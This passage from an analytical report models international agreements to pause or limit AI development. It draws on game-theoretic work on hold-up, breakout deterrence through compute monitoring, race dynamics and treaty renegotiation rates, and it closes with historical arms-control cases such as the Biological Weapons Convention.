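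A party that has invested can meet a strict limit more easily, so the others press it to accept one, while a party that has not invested can demand a looser limit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Parties that foresee it invest less before the talks. Sometimes they invest even less than they would if no talks were coming, because they also expect the agreement to reduce the harm.

If investment falls far enough, short agreements leave everyone worse off than no agreement. In Harstad's one-period example with n parties, this happens when the cost of investing exceeds n/(n − 1) in the model's units. The threshold is 2 for two parties and close to 1 for a large group, so a deal between two rivals is the least vulnerable to this problem. It is lower if the technology is long-lasting and the parties care about the future.

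A longer term postpones the hold-up problem but commits the parties to limits before they know which ones they will need. The best term is therefore longer when hold-up is severe and shorter when the future is very uncertain.

Renegotiation does not cause this harm if the old limits remain in force until the parties agree on new ones. Suppose those limits are stricter than the parties will eventually want. A party that has invested can tolerate them, but one that has not would suffer under them and so bargains from a weak position. This restores the incentive to invest, and the parties can still relax the limits at the end. In Harstad's 2012 model, this arrangement produces the best possible outcome if everyone complies with what they have signed. Parties might not comply with a weakly verified agreement, and strict default limits would make cheating more tempting.

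For AI, the comparable investment might be research into useful systems that need less computing power. A government that had done this research would lose less by accepting a low cap. If an interim agreement simply expired, the government's rivals could insist that it take the lowest cap, so it would have less reason to do the research.

The threat of expiry can also encourage participation. In Harstad and Marco Battaglini's 2016 model, countries sign a long agreement if enough of them take part. If one stays out and the others expect it to return, they sign only a short agreement. Short agreements discourage investment, which hurts the absent country too and makes staying out less attractive. In a common type of model where countries can also agree on investments, coalitions have at most three members. With this threat, they can grow well beyond that. The threat matters little when only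 two governments are needed, but it could help bring other AI developers into their agreement.

Waiting without any agreement creates similar incentives. Beccherle and Tirole (2011) find that parties expecting a future deal behave worse in the meantime to improve their bargaining position. Governments that expected a cap on AI chips in three years would have a reason to build data centres first, because a cap that closed working data centres would cost them more, and they could then demand a higher cap. The earlier calculation did not include damage from such behaviour. If that damage exceeded 10.8 on the same scale, signing early would be better than waiting. An early agreement that limited construction could prevent some of the damage, but a promise only to negotiate by a certain date might increase it.

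### When power shifts

The coffee exporters' relative strength changed gradually, and Brazil still held nearly a third of the quota after two decades. AI might shift power between states much faster. Fearon points out that the threat of retaliation may fail if a deal changes the parties' future bargaining power, because the injured side may later be too weak to retaliate.

Robert Powell analysed the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When power is shifting quickly, the rising side would like to promise moderation but will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining side may then prefer to fight immediately, even if both sides know that fighting is wasteful.

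Suppose two rivals, one of them declining, can share benefits worth 10 now and 100 later, and a confrontation destroys a fifth of whatever is still to come. A confrontation today would leave 88, of which the declining side could expect half, or 44. A later confrontation would leave 80, of which its rival could win 90% by force, so the rival would accept no less than 72 in any later deal. The most the declining side can get by waiting is all 10 of today's benefits and 28 later, or 38 in total. It therefore chooses confrontation now, although this destroys 22 that the two could have shared.

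The chance of renegotiation is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether governments should agree on AI early. Renegotiation might be almost certain because the stronger side insists on it, and the new terms might be worse for the weaker side than the old ones. A short agreement period helped the coffee exporters agree, but it would worry any government that expected to be behind when the period ended. However, an early limit that slowed both sides would also slow the shift in power, making later promises easier to believe.

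### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about the future balance of power can also help states reach an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper, suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They call this opportunity a veil of ignorance, after the idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know their future position. They argue that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

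Both options give an average share of 20%, so a government's preference depends on how averse it is to risk. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that a quarter of the world's resources is worth half as much as all of them. A government with a 20% chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 4%. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would accept any share above 64%. That leaves 32% for them to divide, which gives both a strong reason to agree but also a lot to gain by holding out for a larger share.

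A deal also requires the two sides to hold roughly compatible views of their chances of winning. On the same assumption, no division satisfies both if each puts its own chance above about 71%. A government that valued power in proportion to its share would gain nothing from the guarantee, and one that mainly wanted to dominate its rival might refuse any division.

A limited term cannot solve the problem here as it did for coffee, because the agreement is worth having only if it still binds the winner after the race, when the winner would most like to renegotiate. Fearon's model assumes that a breakdown hurts both sides, but a state with superintelligence might get more from ending cooperation than from its share of the deal. The logarithm in his enforcement condition would then be negative, and no detection time would be short enough to satisfy the condition. Even if perfect verification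 revealed the breach at once, the loser could still be unable to respond.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it is "very challenging" to make a leader's promise to share credible, though they think AI itself could help. For that to work, the AI tools for commitment would have to exist before anyone wins. An agreement signed early without them might still create some political or moral pressure, but it would not guarantee the promised share.

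Even an imperfect commitment can be valuable. Suppose the deal required the weaker government to slow its own development, cutting its chance of winning from 20% to 10% if the deal failed. With the same square-root values, accepting a promised 20% share would be worthwhile if the chance that both sides honoured the deal was above about 29%. However, the stronger government benefits from the slowdown whether or not it intends to share, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence that it would keep its word.

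The parties could rely less on promises by dividing some of the power in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. If rivals applied the same idea to each other, a winner would have to seize or replace assets the other side held. But the leading government would have to give up part of its advantage at the start, and it would be least willing to do so if it expected to win.

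## Models of an AI race and how long a pause can hold

### Catching up with a country that stops

A government can pause its AI development for longer without losing its lead if its rival would need a long time to catch up. Gan builds his model of AI agreements around this catch-up time. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country, working at full speed, needs 18 months to get from the first point to the second. Its computing power doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so its research capacity doubles only once a year.

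The other country, the follower, advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast while the follower is far behind and fades as the follower gets close. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + dG / a) / d

months, where G is the gap in capability, d is the share of it that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The formula holds a constant, while Gan's main calculation lets it grow.

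Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both estimates can be true only if the follower depends heavily on diffusion, which initially supplies 81% of its progress in the model. The 12 months are twice what Scher and colleagues allowed for a pause by the United States alone.

In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if both countries pause, it falls to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. The follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause cuts the risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the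 danger from the other's AI. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

A government that restrains only its own companies while it waits for an agreement could increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a ceiling on the monthly risk. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but when the follower is racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This is because the ceiling delays the leader most in the last and most dangerous stretch, which gives the follower time to catch up there.

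### What each side will pay for monitoring

Both countries would gain from a joint pause, but each would gain more by breaking it undetected. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

He builds them from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4. Each country expects half of that control, unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the rival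 does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

Monitoring changes this if it reveals a breakout within the response window, the time the other side has to answer before the breakout succeeds. The other side then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If monitors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

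m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. This is still enough to deter cheating because a government would lose more from a failed breakout than it would gain from a successful one.

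Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In this example, the response window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

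### Why the response window shrinks

Capabilities stay fixed during a pause that both sides respect, but the stock of chips keeps growing. A breakout that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
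|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9, and after that no monitoring arrangement can both deter cheating and satisfy both countries. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. An outside observer would notice no change in either country's AI during these months.

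| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The problem effectively ends at month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, because a breakout after that could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. Matched safety research makes the pause safer by lowering the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperating to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

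The results suggest that better coordination tools can help an existing agreement only if they arrive early enough. If governments signed an agreement with monitoring at Gan's baseline cost, and engineers halved that cost within 19 months, the pause could run its full length. If the same tools arrived in month 24, they would be too late for that agreement. For parties that have already signed, the chance that better tools arrive before the first agreement ends therefore matters more than the chance that they ever arrive. If monitoring with present methods costs over about 74% more than Gan's baseline, no first agreement would be possible, and the parties would have to wait.

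An agreement that ended for this reason need not damage trust much, because both governments could see the date coming and neither would have caught the other cheating. They could plan a review or a restart before then. The damage would probably be greater if one government stopped paying for monitoring without explaining why.

### Near-equal rivals

The results are worse when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could never reach an agreement. Halving that cost makes an agreement possible and shortens the critical window to 3.45 months.

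Between countries with equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. If a small lead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a country breaking the agreement would need to win, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is enough, an agreement can never start. An agreement can last until month 5.7 if the required lead is nine months, until month 12.4 if it is 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

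The last possible date also depends on how much control the leader could expect in an open race. If the leader could expect 55% instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader could expect only 45%, the date would be month 25.7.

Rivals that draw level while they wait would therefore need better tools just to keep a pause as feasible as it was before. Once the follower has caught up in computing power, monitoring must be about 36% cheaper than the baseline before a pause can begin. MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that uncertainty about the winner would help rivals strike a bargain. In Gan's model, the close race that creates this uncertainty also makes the bargain harder to enforce, so the two sides may be unable to police a deal when they most want one.

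### When an agreement comes too early

Gan's payoffs are based on much lower risks than those in his own scenario, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When he puts the scenario's risks into the game, the countries can support cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 of the pause, so an agreement can come too early as well as too late.

At the start of the pause, the leader's threat to restart is not believable. If the leader discovered a breakout and restarted, it would recover its half of control, worth 2, but an 80% chance of catastrophe reduces the expected gain to 0.4. Because active development lowers its payoff by 0.6 compared with waiting, the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The follower knows this, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would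 carry out its threat.

This is the models' clearest case of an agreement that comes too early, but it is a weak argument for postponing talks, because Gan counts the months from the start of a pause that both sides respect. Racing for another six months would not bring the opening date closer unless safety research got ahead of capability in the meantime. The countries would need another way to sustain the pause for its first six months. Gan allows only one response to cheating, which is to restart the race. A government with a less dangerous punishment might not have to wait.

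A lower risk does not solve the problem either. If full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement holds only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 5.3.

### Plan A

Gan presents his model as a test of the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040* (2026), which describes a future where the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

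In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement is supposed to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which few companies can design and few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment for these data centres would take one or two years to develop.

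Plan A begins before that equipment is ready. According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), the world first halts all new training runs, probably by checking that data centres run only existing AI. After a long negotiation, training resumes under a joint regime in which companies open their algorithms to each other. The first stage is much like an interim agreement. The plan's designers accept that slow progress on verification would make it riskier and more expensive, but they would still go ahead.

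They also expect the agreement to end. They think the alternative, a full stop to more capable AI that they call Plan S, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to a worse race. They would therefore use the agreement to develop AI at a controlled pace and solve alignment before the agreement breaks down. Alexander adds that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips might need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them.

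A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline, partly because the two results involve different kinds of cheating. Gan's follower still learns from the leader and has a secret programme whose computing power doubles every six months. Under Plan A, joint control of the factories should keep a hidden stock of chips from growing much. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity grows, so limiting its chips would make that time fall more slowly.

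Joint control would help less if a government openly abandoned the agreement and seized the data centres on its territory. Plan A would fill those data centres with far more computing power than exists today. It would put China's new ones in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly attack them, so that each owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Thomas Larsen, one of the project's authors, concedes in a supplement that the build-up makes sense only if both this destruction and the verification are reliable. Otherwise a collapse would start a faster race than the one the agreement stopped, and the loss of trust counted in the earlier calculation would be only a small part of the damage.

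### A catastrophe that hits everyone

In Gan's model, countries fear catastrophe, and this fear accounts for more than half of their gain from cooperating. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that such fear may do nothing to slow a race that has already begun. He considers a country about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and compares the outcome if it deploys first with the outcome if its rival does.

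Suppose the system turns out safe with probability π, and is then worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D. Deployment costs I. The payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Being first is better by πV − I, however bad the catastrophe would be. The table uses invented values of 80% for π, 100 for V and 10 for I.

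| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Payoff from being first | Payoff from being second | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

With a loss of 1,000, both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but each still prefers to go first. Tan calls conditions like these the "suicide region". Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, a larger loss can speed countries up if each thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If a government puts the chance of safety at 80% for itself and 70% for its rival, a loss of 1,000 adds another 100 to its gain from going first.

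In Tan's model, a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. This counts against postponing an agreement in the hope that an accident will create the political will for a better one.

Verification partly restores the value of waiting. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is years from deployment, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and deploy only when the expected benefits exceed the risks. But monitoring would also reveal when the rival was close to deployment. The country that was behind might then deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. Better verification could therefore make an agreement more stable for most of its duration but trigger a race near the end.

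Tan would prevent the sprint by sharing the prize with the loser. With D at 1,000 in the example, his formula requires the loser to receive about 49% before the race slows to the best pace for the two countries together. Guaranteeing the loser 20%, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse used, would raise the prize at which countries start to race only from 12.5 to about 21, far below the 512.5 above which deployment is worthwhile for the two together.

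### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. Its model also has two countries and a shared catastrophe, but it lets both countries hold back. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one holds back, its chance falls to x. If either races, both suffer a shared loss of c.

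Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is less than c, mutual restraint is stable because neither country benefits from abandoning it first, but mutual racing is stable too. In the table, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, so the gain from racing alone is 24.

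| Country's choice and rival's choice | Country's payoff if c is 10 | Country's payoff if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Country races, rival holds back | 74 | 44 |
| Country holds back, rival races | 26 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |

This table shows Tan's cancellation. If the rival races, racing is better than holding back by 24 in both columns, whatever the shared cost. The models differ only in what a country should expect its rival to do. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given and replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins.

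On these payoffs, a country should hold back if it believes the probability that its rival will also hold back is above 24 / c. When c is 40 the threshold is 60%, and when c is 100 it is 24%. Weak verification may therefore be enough for an early agreement if both governments believe the danger is very high. If they think it is moderate, they need much better evidence of what the other is doing. If they think it is small, restraint is not stable in a single round.

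Repetition can make restraint stable even then. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and once either country races, both race in every later round. Suppose c is 10, and in each round without AGI a country earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 5 if it races alone. The threat of a permanent race then deters both countries from racing as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below about 40%. Above that, too few further rounds are expected for the threat to work. This favours signing while AGI still seems distant, but the threat also depends on each side being able to detect the other's acceleration, and detection may be weakest early on.

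Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They point out that the usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. On those assumptions, a race would also risk a great-power war and the loss of control over AI, so each state should prefer restraint if it can trust the other to do the same.

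### Assumed payoffs and conditional dates

None of these models estimates what governments want. Gan says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and a modest change to another of his inputs would remove the 18.9-month limit. He assumes that a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance were above 34%, even a successful breakout would be worth less than cooperation, so neither country would want to cheat on a rival that kept its word. The countries would then only have to reassure each other, as in the more hopeful case of the RAND model.

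The limit also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes that a follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen leader. But in his simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Passing the leader matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as an attack.

These models leave out several features of real agreements. The monitors in Gan's model never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring includes money but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. The countries also cannot renegotiate, although cheaper monitoring in month 15 would be an obvious occasion to do so. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If only one expected a catastrophe, it would want restraint while the other raced. Tan's model depends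 on the winner taking nearly everything, so his case against waiting weakens if the runner-up can copy the winner's AI within months.

The dates therefore depend on the chosen inputs, and Gan warns against reading them as the expected lifetime of a treaty. Some barely change if the takeoff takes twice as long. For example, lengthening it from 18 to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The last date depends most on the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring, both of which governments could measure far more easily than how much a rival values control of the future.

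## Statistics on how often treaties are revised

The 50% chance of renegotiation in the worked example was an assumption, and existing treaties offer some evidence for a better figure. Estimating it requires knowing whether a treaty lets its parties revise it, whether they do so, and whether the revision strengthens verification.

### What treaties allow

Koremenos, who studied the coffee agreements, also assembled a random sample of treaties called the Continent of International Law (COIL). She drew it from the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members must register their agreements. The series held over 50,000 agreements by 2009. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes how she listed the agreements under selected headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, put each list in random order and checked each agreement against her criteria. At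 least two trained coders then independently read each text and answered several hundred questions about it. Other people judged what problem the parties had been trying to solve.

The finished sample has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. Most have a fixed term, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the project. The average agreement also has a withdrawal clause. Some kind of flexibility appears in 96% of the sample, but this is not the share of treaties that provide for renegotiation. Koremenos uses "flexibility" broadly, and her chapters on it also cover vague wording and reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty.

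Monitoring provisions are less common. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) counted them in a version of the sample with one more agreement.

| Subject | Agreements | Number with monitoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 60 | 58% |
| Environment | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Human rights | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| Disarmament | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Other security | 38 | 21 | 55% |
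| All | 235 | 134 | 57% |

The figure for disarmament is based on nine agreements, and monitoring includes states' reports on themselves. Only five of the eight monitored agreements call for regular checks. The count also leaves out most spying by satellite and other national means, because treaties seldom mention it.

States may monitor disarmament so often because they rarely sign disarmament agreements that they cannot check. Another of Koremenos's figures fits this explanation. In an earlier version of the sample, uncertainty about whether other parties were complying was a significant problem for 52% of human rights agreements but only 8% of security agreements (two of 25). This problem would be severe for a weakly verified limit on AI, so very few security agreements in the sample resemble one.

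Koremenos's criteria also exclude some of the agreements that matter most here. She left out agreements meant mainly to arrange later negotiations, and agreements too vague for an observer to tell whether a state had complied. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI would probably be excluded as too vague.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) used the sample to test her theory that states limit an agreement's duration when they cannot foresee its effects. Her coders rated uncertainty as high if outside events could substantially change who gained from the agreement, or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. Fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was high and where states were more averse to risk, and less common where such terms were burdensome. Governments that signed an early agreement on AI would therefore probably limit its duration.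 Because states choose fixed terms where they already expect to need changes, a simple comparison of treaties with and without them cannot show whether the terms cause revision.

### Exit clauses and notice periods

A state that can leave a treaty can press the others to revise it by threatening to leave. Easy exit also makes a treaty more likely to collapse, so many treaties require notice before withdrawal. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but because of these rules it was outside the agreement for only 107 days before a new president brought it back.

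Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) connects the design of exit clauses to the problem a treaty addresses, such as an incentive to cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out two ways these clauses could encourage states to join. They insure a state against changes in its circumstances or the departure of others, and a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden exit. In Gan's baseline model of a joint pause, a year's notice would cover the time the follower needs to catch up. However, notice gives no protection against a breakout.

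A treaty without an exit clause is harder to leave. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give 12 months' notice. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that one of the convention's drafters wanted disarmament treaties without an exit clause to continue indefinitely. The other drafters disagreed over his list of permanent treaties and settled on the vaguer rule.

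If all the parties to a treaty agree, they can revise it without a special clause, end it at any time, or replace it with a later one on the same subject. A renegotiation clause can get a reluctant government to negotiate, but it cannot make that government accept better inspections.

### How often governments revise

COIL cannot show how often states use these clauses, because Koremenos counts a renegotiated agreement as a new one. The UN's totals give a rough idea. In 2013, 500 new agreements entered into force and states modified 248 existing ones, or about 0.5% of the 50,000 agreements on the register a few years earlier.

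The most detailed figures are for bilateral investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other. Almost all of them allow withdrawal or renegotiation after an initial term, usually ten years. Of 2,043 such treaties that entered into force from 1962 to 2007, governments had renegotiated 177, or about 9%, by 2010. They replaced about 60% of these with a new treaty and amended the rest. A quarter of the renegotiations happened within nine years of the treaty entering into force.

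A treaty had about a 0.6% chance of being renegotiated in any given year, or about 6% over ten years. The number of renegotiations per year rose from the first known case in 1986 to 22 in each of 2009 and 2010. Even the later pace implies only about a 10% chance over a decade.

Governments often signed these treaties without understanding them. Many treaties let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration, and governments learned from the resulting cases how much their promises limited domestic policy. In South Africa, European investors challenged rules on black ownership in mining. The case was settled, but it led the government to reconsider its investment treaties.

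Statistical estimates support this account. About 15% of treaties would be renegotiated within 30 years if their parties had faced no recent claims, compared with about 25% if the parties had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. A rise in disputes worldwide had no such effect, so governments seem to have learned mainly from their own cases. If the same is true of AI, a dispute between the parties may do more to prompt revision than a successful trial of chip monitoring elsewhere.

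Joining the European Union, which required some new members to change their treaties, raised the 30-year figure from 16% to 28%. Changes in the two countries' relative wealth made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that a state demands new terms whenever it grows stronger, although few investment treaties bind military rivals.

These rates probably understate the chance of renegotiation in the worked example, which applies only after better tools have arrived. Many investment treaties went unchanged because neither government saw a reason to change them. Treaties with recent disputes or a new EU member are closer comparisons, but even they had less than a 30% chance of revision over three decades.

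Agreements that expire are different because the parties must act to continue cooperating. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on American farm exports between 1957 and 1967, each with new quantities. By the fourth, they had added delivery periods and limits on how much could be shipped. Koremenos uses such cases to criticise Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which found that formal US treaties last longer than executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nyarko's method counts an agreement as a failure when it disappears from the US government's list, even if it ended on schedule and a successor replaced it. Data on how long treaties survive therefore cannot be used to measure how often they are renegotiated.

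### Revisions that strengthen verification

A revision can also weaken an agreement. China and Germany gave investors better access to arbitration when they renegotiated, while the Czech Republic added exceptions for national security and India sought more freedom to regulate. Counting every renegotiation as an upgrade would therefore overstate the chance that an AI agreement will be strengthened later.

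Arms control is a closer comparison but offers very few cases. Catalogues such as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) allow a rough count. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed five bilateral agreements limiting strategic weapons or nuclear explosions, with little or no provision for on-site inspections. The two on underground explosions gained much stronger inspection rules in 1990, 14 and 16 years after they were signed. The 1991 START treaty introduced inspections for the kinds of weapons covered by another two, but by then one of those agreements had expired and the United States had abandoned the other. The fifth, which limited missile defences, never gained inspections, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

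By a strict count, the parties upgraded two of the five agreements. The count rises to four if it includes the two that START eventually succeeded, but no upgrade came within ten years. The delay came more from Soviet reluctance to admit inspectors than from missing technology, so better tools would not have been enough.

Even parties that have accepted inspections can lose them between agreements. START expired in 2009 before its successor was in force, and American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for over a year. Inspections also don't guarantee that a treaty will last. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for them, but Russia announced its withdrawal in June 2023, during the war in Ukraine. That war is the background to *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025).

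### Missing treaties and poor comparisons

All these records leave out agreements that governments considered but never signed. Some of those negotiations presumably failed because one side feared it could never change the terms, so the treaties that governments signed would be easier to revise than the ones they rejected. Governments that rush to sign an AI agreement because they fear losing the chance might accept terms they would have refused with more time. That agreement could then be less likely to be renegotiated than past treaties were.

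Investment treaties are also a poor guide to arms control because their breaches are easy to see. Koremenos and Raustiala found that 93% of monitored investment agreements rely on complaints alone, with no regular checks. This works because a company knows when a government has seized its factory. Outsiders might not know about a secret AI programme, so the parties to a weak AI agreement might never have the disputes that prompted governments to revise their investment treaties. If a violation were discovered, it could destroy the agreement before anyone proposed an amendment.

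### A range for the renegotiation chance

The closest records differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Record | Within about ten years | Over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Investment treaties, any revision | 6% | About 16% in 30 years |
| Investment treaties with several recent disputes, any revision | No separate estimate | About 25% in 30 years |
| US–Soviet limits from the 1970s, stronger verification | 0 of 5 | 2 to 4 of 5 in 20 years |
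| Coffee agreements with quotas, new quotas | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The coffee agreements had the highest revision rate, but each had a fixed term and all the exporters could see how the market had changed. The agreements show that planned renegotiation can work, but they don't show that rivals will use it to accept inspectors.

A reasonable range for the chance of renegotiation is 10% to 80%. For an agreement that merely permits revision, the chance is perhaps 10% to 30%. A chance above 50% requires conditions such as a fixed term, a shared wish to continue and a rival already willing to open its facilities. These ranges are judgements, since no dataset follows weakly verified agreements from signature to the arrival of better tools. None of the US–Soviet agreements was upgraded quickly, which is a reason to choose a lower figure if the parties have only a few years to complete the upgrade.

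In the worked example, if the chance of renegotiation is 10%, signing early is better only if the closing chance is above 59%. If the chance of renegotiation is 80%, that threshold falls to 33%. At the original closing chance of 30%, signing early is better only if renegotiation is more than 87.5% likely, and none of these records supports a figure that high.

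## Case histories of agreements signed early

Four agreements from the 1960s and 1970s help show why some governments improved a weak agreement while others left theirs alone, which counts of revised treaties do not explain. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty could not properly check each other's conduct when they signed. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, put off a dispute over who would control it. The states that wrote the Outer Space Treaty did not settle who may own what a company mines on the Moon.

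### The Biological Weapons Convention

Until 1969, diplomats negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. In July of that year, Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the United States supported it. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States expected a reliable chemical ban to take longer because armies had used chemical weapons in war and many states kept stocks to deter others. In November, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a joint ban but dropped this demand in March 1971, and governments began signing the convention in April 1972.

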